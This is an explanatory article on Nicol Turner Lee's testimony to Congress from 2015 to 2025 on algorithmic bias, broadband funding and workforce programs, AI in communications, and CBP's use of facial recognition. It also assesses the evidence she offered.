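# Nicol Turner Lee's testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence, bias and broadband

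## Who Turner Lee is and how she came to testify

Nicol Turner Lee is a sociologist who studies who has internet access and who gains or loses when companies and governments let software make decisions. She is a senior fellow in Governance Studies at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., and directs its Center for Technology Innovation. House and Senate committees have called her as a witness since at least 2015, first on internet regulation and later on broadband, facial recognition and artificial intelligence (AI).

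Turner Lee has a bachelor's degree from Colgate University and a doctorate in sociology from Northwestern. According to her Brookings Institution staff biography, *Nicol Turner Lee*, she worked earlier at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies. She was the first head of its Media and Technology Institute, where she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later cited that study in its National Broadband Plan. She then became chief research and policy officer of the Multicultural Media, Telecom and Internet Council (MMTC), an advocacy group. She has also told Congress that she once did some work with the cable industry. By March 2019 she was a fellow at Brookings, and McBeath (2020), in *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director of the Brookings Center*, reported her promotion in June 2020.

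Much of her work concerns the digital divide, the gap between people with and without usable, affordable internet access, devices and skills. Brookings published her book on the subject, *Digitally Invisible: How the Internet Is Creating the New Underclass*, in 2024. In *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019), she told a House subcommittee that 22 percent of rural residents, 35 percent of people without a high school degree and 13 percent of African Americans lacked high-speed internet access. She cites a Census report and a Pew Research Center article about Americans who do not use the internet at all, so these figures probably mix two different measures.

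Her smartphone figures matter more to the argument. White, Black and Hispanic Americans owned smartphones at nearly the same rate, about 75 to 77 percent, but 35 percent of Hispanic Americans and 24 percent of Black Americans had no other way to get online, compared with 14 percent of White Americans. Turner Lee's broadband research led her to work on AI because she saw the people who relied on their phones as the most exposed to whatever an app or platform does to them, since they have no alternative.

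In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab at Brookings, which promotes nondiscriminatory AI in the United States and the Global South. The lab brings together people from government, civil society, universities and industry to work out policies, according to *Nicol Turner Lee*, a profile by ITIF, another Washington think tank. She does not speak for Brookings when she testifies. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), filed for a House hearing on September 17, she states that she appears "in my individual capacity."

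### How a hearing works

A committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, calls a hearing and invites most of the witnesses. The minority party may invite its own, usually fewer. The official transcript of the September 2025 hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), labels only one of the three witnesses, Turner Lee, a "Minority Witness." Republicans held the House, so she was the Democrats' choice. The other two witnesses came from a technology trade association and the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group.

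Each witness files written testimony beforehand and then speaks briefly. Chairwoman Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, swore in the three witnesses, told them that members had read their statements and gave each five minutes to speak. Spoken and written testimony can differ considerably. Turner Lee's written testimony from 2019 runs to 18 pages with footnotes, but at that hearing she spoke from a short summary that included at least one figure missing from the written version.

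Members then take turns asking questions, again for five minutes each, and the answers count against the time. A member who wants to hear from several witnesses has to interrupt, as Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, did to Turner Lee in 2019. Afterwards members can send written questions, and the committee prints the answers with the transcript. In 2019 members had ten business days to send their questions. After a 2015 hearing, four senators, one Republican and three Democrats, sent questions to Turner Lee, and her replies are in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action* (2015).

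A congressional hearing can put evidence and objections on the public record, where members and their staff may draw on them when drafting legislation, and show a chair how much support a proposal has. Many hearings consider no bill, and those that do cannot change its text. Amendments and committee votes happen at a separate meeting, the markup, after which a bill still needs a majority in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

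Turner Lee's two appearances on January 21, 2015 did concern a bill. Republican leaders had drafted a law on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. *Hearing on Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action* (2015), from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats, lists the draft among the hearing documents. She testified for MMTC. Next TV's *MMTC Backs Carefully Crafted Net Neutrality Legislation* reports that she supported legislation provided that it protected consumers, and that she likened the opportunity to Congress's passage of the Civil Rights, Voting Rights and Fair Housing Acts. The draft never became law, and the FCC adopted its own rules the following month.

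| Date | Chamber | Committee | Hearing title | Subject | Party in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2015 | House | Energy and Commerce, communications subcommittee | Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action | Draft net neutrality bill | Republican |
| January 21, 2015 | Senate | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Protecting the Internet and Consumers Through Congressional Action | Net neutrality legislation | Republican |
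| March 6, 2019 | House | Energy and Commerce, consumer protection subcommittee | Inclusion in Tech: How Diversity Benefits All Americans | Technology workforce and biased products | Democratic |
| September 17, 2025 | House | Oversight and Government Reform, cybersecurity and information technology subcommittee | Shaping Tomorrow: The Future of Artificial Intelligence | AI progress, work and regulation | Republican |
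| September 18, 2025 | House | Financial Services, digital assets and AI subcommittee | Unlocking the Next Generation of AI in the U.S. Financial System … | AI in finance | Republican |

Brookings published the last of these statements as *Recommendations for responsible use of AI in financial services* (2025). The hearings between those of 2019 and 2025 took place on April 29, 2021; on February 9, May 3 and July 27, 2022; in late 2023; and on March 21, 2024. They dealt with broadband, facial recognition at the border, and AI in communications and in government policy. Democrats controlled both chambers in 2021 and 2022, and Republicans took the House in January 2023.

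### Algorithmic bias

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. Turner Lee's main example in 2019 was COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Judges consult such scores when deciding on bail or the length of a sentence.

In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from a Florida county. It found that about 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high risk score, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. Both statements can be true, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

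Suppose the program rates 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and labels 50 people in group A high risk but only 20 in group B. In both groups, police later rearrest 60 percent of the people rated high risk and 20 percent of those rated low risk, so the program looks fair in the sense that its label means the same thing for everyone. But of the 60 people in group A who are not rearrested, 20 were labeled high risk, or one in three. Of the 72 in group B who are not rearrested, 8 had that label, or one in nine. A person in group A who was never going to be rearrested is therefore three times as likely to be wrongly labeled high risk, which could mean months in jail before trial.

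When two groups have different overall rearrest rates, no program that makes errors can equalize both measures. Turner Lee cites a ProPublica article about this result, but only to support the simpler claim that many such programs are inaccurate or reflect stereotypes.

Turner Lee gave her own explanation when Representative Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked her about COMPAS at the hearing. She said that African Americans are more likely to be arrested, so they are overrepresented in the data the program learns from and receive heavier penalties as a result. If police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, part of the difference between the two groups in the calculation comes from policing, but the program treats it as a difference between the defendants themselves. This mechanism is plausible, but she offered the committee no evidence of how the developer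 had built COMPAS.

### "Inclusion in Tech," March 2019

That exchange took place at the earliest hearing in the table on algorithmic bias. The subcommittee's Democratic majority had called it to discuss the lack of diversity in the technology workforce. In a memorandum for members, *Hearing on "Inclusion in Tech"* (2019), staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported that the share of Black workers in technical jobs at eight of the largest companies had risen only from 2.5 percent in 2014 to 3.1 percent in 2017. The staff wrote more cautiously about the effect on products, saying that "some argue" the lack of diversity contributes to bias.

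Turner Lee gave two main causes of algorithmic bias, unrepresentative training data and design teams that lacked members of the groups a product affects, and she often did not separate them. In 2015, Google's photo software labeled two Black people as "gorillas." The developer said he had not anticipated how badly the software would handle darker faces. Turner Lee attributed the failure to training images that mostly showed white people and, "most likely," to the absence of a diverse team that would have noticed the problem.

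Her evidence for the first cause is much stronger than her evidence for the second. She cites work by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who found that software trained on ordinary text came to associate women's words with the arts, men's words with mathematics and engineering, and European American names with pleasant words, without anyone designing it to. For the second cause, she cites individual embarrassing incidents, such as a photo app that lightened the skin of Black users, and figures on how few Black and Hispanic people the companies employ. She did not compare the products of diverse teams with those of other teams, as the claim would require. Two of her other cases, Airbnb hosts who rejected guests by race and Uber drivers who canceled on riders with "black sounding" names, are about prejudiced users of a platform.

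Under questioning, Turner Lee added some causes of bias that her written statement hardly develops. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Inclusion in Tech* (2020), she told Representative Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, that technology companies do not collect demographic data, so their systems guess a person's identity from a zip code, a profile picture or purchases. She suggested that companies might in some cases ask consumers for such data, with their permission, to check for bias. She told Representative Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, that a university researcher has to satisfy an ethics board before studying people, whereas a company with a proprietary algorithm is in a race to market.

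Her spoken claim that facial recognition had wrongly associated members of the Congressional Black Caucus with arrest records "90 percent of the time" does not hold up. Soto described what seems to be the test she had in mind, in which the American Civil Liberties Union compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest records. It produced 28 false matches among 535 legislators, or about 5 percent. People of color made up some 20 percent of Congress but 40 percent of the false matches, which is a serious disparity.

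She made three recommendations. Technology companies should recruit and keep more diverse staff, looking in particular to historically Black colleges and universities, which by her figures produce 22 percent of African American graduates. Companies should also examine their algorithms for bias before release, pay attention to the training data and give consumers a way to report how a system has treated them. Congress should review the civil rights laws, including the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and apply them to online services where they fit. She had also invoked these laws in 2015.

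It is less clear how far she wanted to go with it. She told Kelly that the protections should extend to the digital world, though "maybe not" in a punitive way, and she praised self-regulation both in writing and in person, citing Google's ban on advertisements for payday loans. Representative Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, objected that Google and Facebook had acted only after public pressure, and asked whether any company had moved first. Turner Lee named Microsoft, which had withdrawn an application after it began producing antisemitic and racist output. Since Microsoft also acted only after the damage was done, her answer doesn't seem to me to meet McNerney's objection.

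Members of both parties agreed that the industry should hire more widely. Democrats asked Turner Lee about discriminatory products and the law, while Republicans asked about science education, rural students, veterans and workers with disabilities, and none asked any witness about algorithms. When Representative Larry Bucshon of Indiana asked her why the country was having this discussion at all, she replied that the people who consume the technology have no part in the decisions about it. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the senior Republican, asked what keeps employees at a company after they are hired. Turner Lee recommended internal targets, bonuses for executives who meet them and public reporting, "whether it is mandatory or voluntary."

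The subcommittee was not considering a bill of its own. Representative Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat who quoted Turner Lee's written testimony in his opening remarks, said he was reintroducing the Accountable Capitalism Act with language on diversity, but the bill did not become law. In May 2019 Brookings published the paper she had promised McNerney, written with Paul Resnick and Genie Barton. It developed her second recommendation in more detail, proposing that companies complete a "bias impact statement", a list of questions about what an algorithm will decide, whom it could harm and how anyone would detect the harm.

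## Broadband access and AI in communications, 2021 to 2023

Turner Lee testified at four hearings between April 2021 and November 2023, as Congress approved and began spending the largest sum it had ever put into internet access. She mainly argued that cables alone would not close the digital divide. A family on a street with fiber may still lack a computer, the money for the monthly bill, or the skills to apply for a job online, and may have no school, library or community group nearby to help.

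Much of her evidence came from the pandemic. In written testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Connecting Workers and Communities* (2023), she reported that 34 percent of parents said their child had faced at least one technical obstacle to finishing schoolwork. She also wrote that 25 percent of Black teenagers could not complete their homework because they lacked digital access, against 4 percent of white and 6 percent of Hispanic teenagers. This comparison exaggerates the gap because, in the Pew Research Center survey she drew on, the 25 percent includes Black teenagers who had the problem at least sometimes, while the other two figures count only teenagers who had it often. Among Black teenagers, 13 percent had it often, about three times the white figure.

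### The Tech New Deal and the infrastructure law

The first of the four hearings was on April 29, 2021, before the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax and trade law. Most broadband bills go to other committees. The larger question on broadband in Congress that spring was what should follow emergency aid. Congress had already created the Emergency Broadband Benefit, a $3.2 billion fund that took up to $50 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, according to the House Subcommittee on Communications and Technology's *Connecting America* (2021), the transcript of a February hearing.

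Turner Lee had proposed her own solution, a "Tech New Deal," in a January 2021 Brookings article. In the 1930s the federal government brought electricity to farms through the Rural Electrification Administration and hired unemployed people through the Civilian Conservation Corps. She wanted the government to do both for broadband by building networks and paying people from poorly connected places to install them and teach their neighbors. Every schoolchild would have affordable service and a device, and their parents would receive training. Banks, retailers and other businesses that gain from online customers would invest alongside the telecommunications companies. She told the Senate a good deal about the plan's purpose but gave no budget, which makes the plan hard to compare with other uses of the same money.

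By the second hearing, on February 9, 2022, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act was three months old, and the question had become how to spend the money it provided. The House Select Committee on Economic Disparity and Fairness in Growth, chaired by Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, could do little about that directly. Its senior Republican, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, had described its work as a "fact-finding mission" (Congressional Record, 2021), and the committee ceased to exist in January 2023 (Representative Himes's office, *Select Committee on Economic Disparity and Fairness in Growth*). The witnesses included Rick Wade of the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby (Wade, 2022, *Testimony of Rick C. Wade*).

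Turner Lee (2022), in *Building for the Future*, praised Congress and the White House for treating broadband as infrastructure, like water, transport and electricity. According to her later summary, she also told the committee that the broadband funding needed a coherent strategy, and proposed the Tech New Deal as one. Both she and the *Opening Statement* (2022) from Senator Luján's office put the funding at $65 billion. She called this more than quadruple the $4.7 billion for online access in the 2009 stimulus, but it is nearly fourteen times as much. Most of the money went to the programs below.

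| Program | Amount | What Congress meant it to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) | $42.5 billion | Construction of networks, through grants to states |
| Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) | $14.2 billion | Discounts on internet bills and devices for eligible households |
| Digital Equity Act | $2.75 billion | Digital skills, adoption and state plans |
| Tribal Broadband Connectivity Program | $2 billion | Internet access on tribal lands |
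| ReConnect | $2 billion | Rural networks |
| Middle Mile | $1 billion | Lines that link local networks to the wider internet |

Congress had accepted part of her argument. About a quarter of the money was for affordability, devices and skills, and nearly all the rest was for networks. In 2023 she described the Digital Equity Act and tribal funds as parts of BEAD, but Congress had funded them separately, and the programs have since had different outcomes.

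### Who would build the networks

The Senate hearing of May 3, 2022 dealt with the shortage of workers to build the broadband networks Congress had funded. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired the employment subcommittee, and Mike Braun of Indiana was its senior Republican. Several senators promoted their own training bills, though the subcommittee was not voting on them. Two of the other witnesses ran small internet providers in rural Indiana, and the third, Dan Hendricks, directed electrical apprenticeships in Colorado.

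Turner Lee told the senators that the law would create 160,000 broadband jobs. Her written testimony gives the figure as 160,000 job-years, and she explained in a footnote that ten job-years could be ten jobs for one year or one job for ten years. If the work took five years, 160,000 job-years would come to 32,000 jobs. Installers and repairers of telecommunications equipment accounted for 36,000 of the 160,000 job-years. She arrived at 650,000 job-years by adding jobs at suppliers and at businesses where the new workers spend their wages, using projections from the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

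She expected most of these jobs to be long-term careers because 77 percent of infrastructure workers operate existing assets, while the rest design or build them. That figure comes from a 2014 Brookings study of people already working in all kinds of infrastructure, so it is weak evidence about jobs that depend on a single round of construction money. The job estimates, for which she cites a Brookings article from March 2021 and the Massachusetts paper from September 2020, also predate the law.

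Other forecasts varied widely. The Wireless Infrastructure Association, a trade group, told the subcommittee to expect 500,000 new direct broadband jobs through 2025. In her 2023 testimony, Turner Lee cited an industry estimate of 850,000 and a prediction of 200,000 by the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, without reconciling them. The underlying problem, as she had told the senators in 2022, was that federal statistics did not classify broadband jobs well enough for anyone to count them. One of her five proposals was for the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to fix this.

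Her other four proposals concerned training. She asked for more registered apprenticeships, in which people earn wages while they learn, and for community colleges to design courses with employers who would guarantee jobs to graduates. A Digital Service Corps, run by the federal agency responsible for AmeriCorps, would pay beginners a stipend for work such as installing fiber and teaching older people to use the internet. She also wanted an office of innovation in every school district, because schools that taught science and engineering rarely taught the basics of fiber optics to students who might not go to college.

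Turner Lee's best evidence was a study of LaunchCode, a St. Louis organization that offered free evening classes followed by paid apprenticeships. By her account, the program raised participants' chances of a job in science or technology by 12 percentage points. But staff admitted people to the apprenticeships only after a readiness check, so some of those who finished might have done well anyway. The program also trained people for technology jobs in general, so the same model is less certain to produce fiber installers in the rural areas that needed them.

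Hendricks explained the shortage differently. He said he could recruit apprentices "all day long" but had no projects to place them on, so they would get classroom teaching but no practice. He wanted the government to require registered apprentices on the broadband projects it funded. If he was right, recruiting more workers, as Turner Lee proposed, would have done little until construction began. Ron Holcomb, who ran the Indiana electricity and internet cooperative Tipmont, added that a worker trained at 30 is out of date by 33 unless the employer keeps paying for training.

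No senator challenged her figures. Hickenlooper asked which broadband careers were most in demand, and she named installation and maintenance first, then customer service and the management of networks that now run largely on software. When Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about apprenticeships, Turner Lee said that many people could not reach the programs without help such as transportation vouchers, tuition money and bilingual materials. She made the same argument about broadband, that a network is of little use to people who cannot get access to it.

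Braun agreed with her about the need for training but not about how to provide it. He asked whether the country needed better career guidance well beyond broadband, given $1.6 trillion in student debt. She agreed that the skills would transfer, and urged states to use the infrastructure money as an incentive to train workers. Braun replied that the federal government was deep in debt, and that businesses and school districts could do much of this locally at hardly any cost. The Indiana providers partly supported him. Brent Gillum's company, LightStream, had started a scholarship for local students to attend a community college three hours away, because technicians it hired from that college kept moving home. But Gillum, who had 25 employees, also wanted some of the BEAD money to pay for training.

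### AI and the "digitally invisible"

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's communications subcommittee held the fourth hearing, "Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications," on November 14, 2023. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, chaired the exploratory hearing. The Republican majority wanted to know how AI could raise productivity, what it offered different parts of the telecommunications industry and how to keep training data fair and private, according to RBR's *Latta Convenes Hearing To Tackle AI and Communications*. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, suggested in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023) that AI might detect scam calls and keep networks running in a disaster.

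Turner Lee began with the 8.3 million homes and businesses that still lacked access to high-speed broadband. She described cities using AI to time traffic signals and agencies considering chatbots to guide people through benefits applications. These improvements are all designed for residents who are online. As agencies replace telephone lines and offices with such systems, people without a connection lose more than before, and workers without AI skills fall further behind those who have them.

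Her second point was that AI systems learn from records of what people do, and people who are rarely online leave few records. She calls them "digitally invisible." Network companies can use AI to manage traffic and plan investment. Their systems may rely on measures such as usage and speed, which can stand in for a neighborhood's income or race. A poor area with slow service would show low usage, which a system might treat as low demand. The company would then invest elsewhere, and usage would stay low.

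This worry is reasonable and follows from how such systems learn, but Turner Lee did not identify a company whose software had steered broadband away from a neighborhood. Her examples of actual harm came from policing and facial analysis. Her closest example from a city was a remedy, Baltimore's requirement that scooter companies place a share of their scooters in "equity zones."

Turner Lee and Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology trade group, disagreed about using AI for broadband maps, which the government uses to decide which places qualify for construction grants. According to the Benton Institute's *House Communications Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps*, Lang proposed that a machine learning model could use past data to identify buildings that the maps had probably marked correctly as having adequate service. Turner Lee answered that rural data might be too sparse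 and poor for this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Subcommittee Witnesses Disagree on AI for Broadband Maps*.

Holcomb's testimony from the year before supports her caution. He told the Senate that internet providers had reported their own coverage, and that a provider with a single customer in a census block could mark the whole block as served. A model trained on those records would also overstate coverage. Lang's proposal could still work where inspectors or residents had checked the past data, but such checks are probably less common in the rural places where the maps matter most.

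She also recommended a national privacy law. Following the economist Catherine Tucker, she warned that companies keep data longer than people expect, use it for new purposes, and collect it about bystanders, as when a scooter rental app requires a photograph that happens to show other people. Members of both parties wanted a national privacy law. Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee's Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists Latta, Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, by then the full committee's chair, among the supporters. Members disagreed about President Biden's new executive order on AI. Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, praised it, while McMorris Rodgers criticized it as insufficiently "market-driven."

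Turner Lee supported the order but warned that the next president could reverse it, as President Trump did in January 2025. She asked Congress to require anyone who uses AI in important decisions about people's lives to disclose it, perhaps through a rating modeled on the Energy Star label for appliances.

### Cost, overbuilding and subsidies

Critics of the broadband programs had three main complaints, of which cost was the strongest. The National Taxpayers Union argues in *Prioritization of Municipal Broadband Leaves Unserved Communities Behind* that fiber is too expensive in rugged, thinly populated areas and that the government should leave room for cheaper technologies. LightStream, for example, had laid 271 miles of fiber past 5,500 addresses by the end of 2021, or about 20 addresses per mile. The remaining 357 miles would pass nearly 4,000, or about 11 per mile, so at the same cost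 per mile, each of these addresses would cost almost twice as much to reach. Holcomb, whose cooperative sells fiber, replied that lines laid now will work for decades and need only new electronics at each end, whereas projects that barely meet the current speed standard will need early replacement.

Overbuilding is the use of public money to build a network where an adequate one exists. The National Taxpayers Union wanted the money to go to unconnected people before anyone upgraded cities and other well-served areas. Turner Lee largely agreed with that order. She approved of the law's priority for unserved places, followed by underserved ones, and wanted job programs in the same communities. But it is difficult to establish who has service. Holcomb said that in one round of Indiana grants, other providers successfully challenged 371 of the census blocks Tipmont had applied for, on the grounds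 that they already had federal money to cover those blocks. They did not have to disclose what they would build or when. Holcomb had an interest in the outcome, but his case shows that a rule against overbuilding can also protect a company that has built very little.

The third complaint was that subsidies went to people who would have paid anyway. Americans for Tax Reform (2021) called broadband subsidies "proven failures" in a letter to a House subcommittee. According to JSI's *US Senate Holds Hearing on 'The State of Universal Service'*, a witness named Lyons made the point more carefully, telling a Senate panel that Lifeline, an older discount on phone and internet service, lacked reliable data on whether it had improved access. In December 2023 four senior Republicans, including Latta and McMorris Rodgers, wrote to the FCC that most ACP money appeared to have gone to households that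 already had broadband.

If only one recipient in five would otherwise have been offline, a discount of $30 a month costs the government $150 a month for each additional household online. In an FCC survey in early 2024, 68 percent of recipients said they had had no service or inconsistent service before the program. This is the best evidence for the subsidy, but it is self-reported and combines two groups that the critics would want to separate.

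The advocacy group Free Press told Congress in 2021 that racial gaps in home internet use remain after accounting for income, education and employment, and cited this as a reason for subsidies. The finding seems to support Turner Lee's broader argument better than it supports subsidies, because a discount may not close a gap that income does not explain. In her 2023 testimony, Turner Lee asked for more money for the Affordable Connectivity Program but gave no figures on how many recipients had previously been offline.

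### What became of the money

Turner Lee told the House in November 2023 that the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) would run out of money by the middle of 2024. The White House had asked Congress for another $6 billion. Turner Lee and her Brookings colleague Jack Malamud had proposed that Congress fund the program permanently by renewing the FCC's expired authority to auction radio frequencies and giving the program some of the proceeds. Congress did neither in time. The program stopped accepting applications in February 2024 and ended on June 1, when about 23 million households were enrolled. Congress renewed the auction authority in July 2025 but did not use it to revive the program.

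The Digital Equity Act grants lasted a little longer, until May 2025, when President Trump called the program racist and unconstitutional and announced its end. The Commerce Department then canceled the grants, and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that had won one, sued that October. Turner Lee had expected the program to provide most of the money for local job training, so its cancellation also damaged her plan for the broadband workforce, and Congress never created the Digital Service Corps.

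BEAD still exists, but its rules changed in June 2025. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs it, withdrew the program's preference for fiber and told states to hold a new round of bidding in which satellite and wireless companies could compete on cost. This was close to what the National Taxpayers Union had wanted. The agency also dropped BEAD's workforce requirements, although Turner Lee had asked the Senate to make training part of the construction program.

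Lisa Blunt Rochester, who questioned Turner Lee about COMPAS in 2019, is now a senator. At a later hearing on AI and communications, she said the administration had cut BEAD funding "by about 74 percent," according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Highlights How AI Will Impact Digital Divides*. She was speaking about rural Delaware, and the figure probably applies to that state, since the agency has put the national savings at about $21 billion, or half the program. When she asked what poor internet access would mean in an economy that relied on AI, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator answered much as Turner Lee had in 2023, saying that people without a connection would miss the benefits of both AI and the internet.

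## Facial recognition at the border, 2022

On July 27, 2022, Turner Lee testified to a House Homeland Security subcommittee about the use of facial recognition by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that checks travelers at the border. The software compares a person's face with stored images to verify or find an identity. Since 1996, Congress has passed several laws requiring a system that records when foreigners enter and leave the country. CBP tested fingerprint readers and iris scanners before settling on facial recognition. By the summer of 2022, it was photographing arriving travelers at every international airport and departing travelers at 26.

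Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Clay Higgins of Louisiana was the senior Republican. They were not considering a bill. Barragán was concerned about bias, privacy and whether CBP was checking what airlines did with the photographs, according to the transcript, *Assessing CBP's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2022).

The other three witnesses were Rebecca Gambler of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress; Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group; and Daniel Tanciar of Pangiam, a company that develops facial recognition. Tanciar had been a CBP officer for 16 years and had helped lead the office that introduced the system.

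### How the Traveler Verification Service works

CBP calls its matching system the Traveler Verification Service. Suppose a flight with 300 passengers is flying to Boston. The airline sends CBP the passenger list, and the service collects photographs of those passengers from passports, visas and earlier border crossings into a gallery for that flight. When the passengers arrive, a camera photographs each of them. The software converts the new photograph into a template, a mathematical description of the face, and compares it with the templates of everyone in the gallery, a process called one-to-many matching. Within about two seconds the officer sees whether there is a match, and then decides whether to admit the traveler.

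If there is no match, the officer can compare the new photograph with the one in the traveler's own passport (one-to-one matching). A traveler who also fails this check may go to secondary inspection, where officers ask more questions and can take fingerprints.

Turner Lee's written testimony, *Mitigating Bias and Equity in Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), describes much the same sequence. Gambler's account differs on the one-to-one check. She said CBP can use this check when it has no passenger list or no photograph on file, as with people who walk across a land border. Tanciar told Higgins that officers also use the check as a second attempt, so Turner Lee was probably right about arrivals.

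She was less accurate about departures. She wrote that a passenger who fails both checks is "considered a security risk." But Tanciar said that at a departure gate the airline's agent normally looks at the passport, scans the boarding pass and lets the person board. She also wrote that the service makes the templates after comparing the photographs, but it makes the templates first and then compares them.

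CBP deletes the new photograph of a US citizen within 12 hours. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), keeps photographs of most foreigners in a database for up to 75 years. Citizens can ask for a manual passport check instead of a photograph, but most foreigners cannot. Scott pointed out that this option covers only the new photograph. A citizen cannot stop CBP from getting the passport photograph from the State Department and putting it in the gallery.

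### What the witnesses asked for

Turner Lee made four recommendations. The first, transparency, had the best evidence. She wanted CBP to tell travelers how it stores and shares their photographs and to let them opt out. She also asked Congress to give foreigners the right to see and correct their records under the Privacy Act of 1974.

GAO had already found that travelers were poorly informed. At the Las Vegas airport in 2019, its staff saw a gate where facial recognition had been running for about two months without a privacy sign. A sign at another gate said that CBP kept citizens' photographs for 14 days, a limit it had replaced more than a year earlier. GAO called CBP's information line five times, and each time either the line did not work or the operator did not know where the agency used the technology.

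Second, she recommended that the systems work equally well across race, gender and age. She said agencies should examine a vendor's algorithm and training data, and independent auditors should keep testing the product once it is in use. As in 2019, she also blamed a lack of diversity among developers without comparing the products of different teams. She named Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from websites, as a government supplier, but acknowledged that CBP denied using it for the entry and exit program.

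Third, she asked for better training, so that officers would know the software's limitations and would not make unreasonable demands of travelers it failed to recognize. She said GAO's 2020 report had found that officers lacked this training. None of the report's five recommendations to CBP concerned training.

Her fourth recommendation, for guardrails where the technology threatens civil or human rights, was the vaguest. She called for regular independent audits, feedback from travelers and respect for existing civil rights law, but she named no use that Congress should prohibit. She noted that more than 200 organizations had signed a call for a global ban on biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance, but wrote that her own testimony was "not calling for a required ban on FRT, at least not currently." On a recent trip home from Berlin, she had used a face scan to skip a long security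 line and had made her connecting flight, but she told the subcommittee that she had no idea where her data had gone.

Scott wanted CBP to stop using facial recognition altogether, and in writing he asked Congress to pass a moratorium on federal use. If the program continued, he had five minimum demands:

- CBP should use only one-to-one matching, with no database or cloud connection.
- It should not use outside services such as Clearview.
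- Law enforcement agencies should not be able to search the system for investigative leads.
- CBP should use the system only to verify identity at entry and exit.
- An independent third party should audit it every year.

The first demand would remove the gallery. A machine would compare the traveler with the passport photograph and then erase the data, leaving much less to steal or reuse for other purposes. But travelers would have to take out their passports again, and CBP would lose much of the convenience it chose the system for.

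Scott cited bias, as Turner Lee did, but his main objection was that even a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous, because people cannot change their faces and the government could identify them from a distance without their knowledge. Better algorithms would address much of Turner Lee's criticism but not this objection. Scott also argued that Congress had authorized the program only for noncitizens, and that CBP's existing checks of names and documents were accurate for 98 to 99 percent of foreign visitors leaving the country.

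Tanciar defended the program. He said that from 2018 through fiscal year 2021 it had processed more than 100 million travelers and caught 46 impostors at airports and 916 at land crossings. That is about one per 100,000 travelers, and he did not say how many officers would have caught without the software. He also compared the software's error rate, below 3 percent, with rates of 30 to 40 percent for people matching unfamiliar faces. The human figures come from deliberately difficult tests, so they probably exaggerate the software's advantage at an inspection booth. His evidence on speed was one airline's report that face scans saved up to nine minutes per flight.

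In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), a summary prepared for the hearing, GAO mainly criticized the program's oversight. It took no position on whether the program should exist. CBP forbids airlines to keep passengers' photographs, but by May 2020 it had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. By July 2022 it had completed five reviews and had three more under way. GAO wanted CBP to audit contractors and its partners at seaports and land crossings as well.

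### How well her evidence fits the border

Turner Lee opened with Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for shoplifting after software wrongly matched him to a grainy image of the thief. She added that The New York Times had found three wrongful arrests of "other Black men," but Williams was one of the three. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

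The case shows how much damage a false positive, a match between two different people, can do. The police had used a poor image to search a very large collection of photographs for an unknown man, whereas CBP looks for a cooperative traveler among the few hundred people on a passenger list. CBP's more common error is a false negative, a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which usually leads to a passport check.

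Her most striking numbers came from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, on photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs misclassified the gender of 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* did not test whether a program could tell that two photographs showed the same person, as CBP's software must.

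*Gender Shades* is still good evidence that a product can work well on average and badly for one group, and that companies may sell it without noticing. It does not provide an error rate for the border. Turner Lee also swapped the study's figures for the share of lighter-skinned people in two collections of photographs. The share was 86.2 percent in Adience, an existing collection, and 53.6 percent in the one the researchers had built to be balanced.

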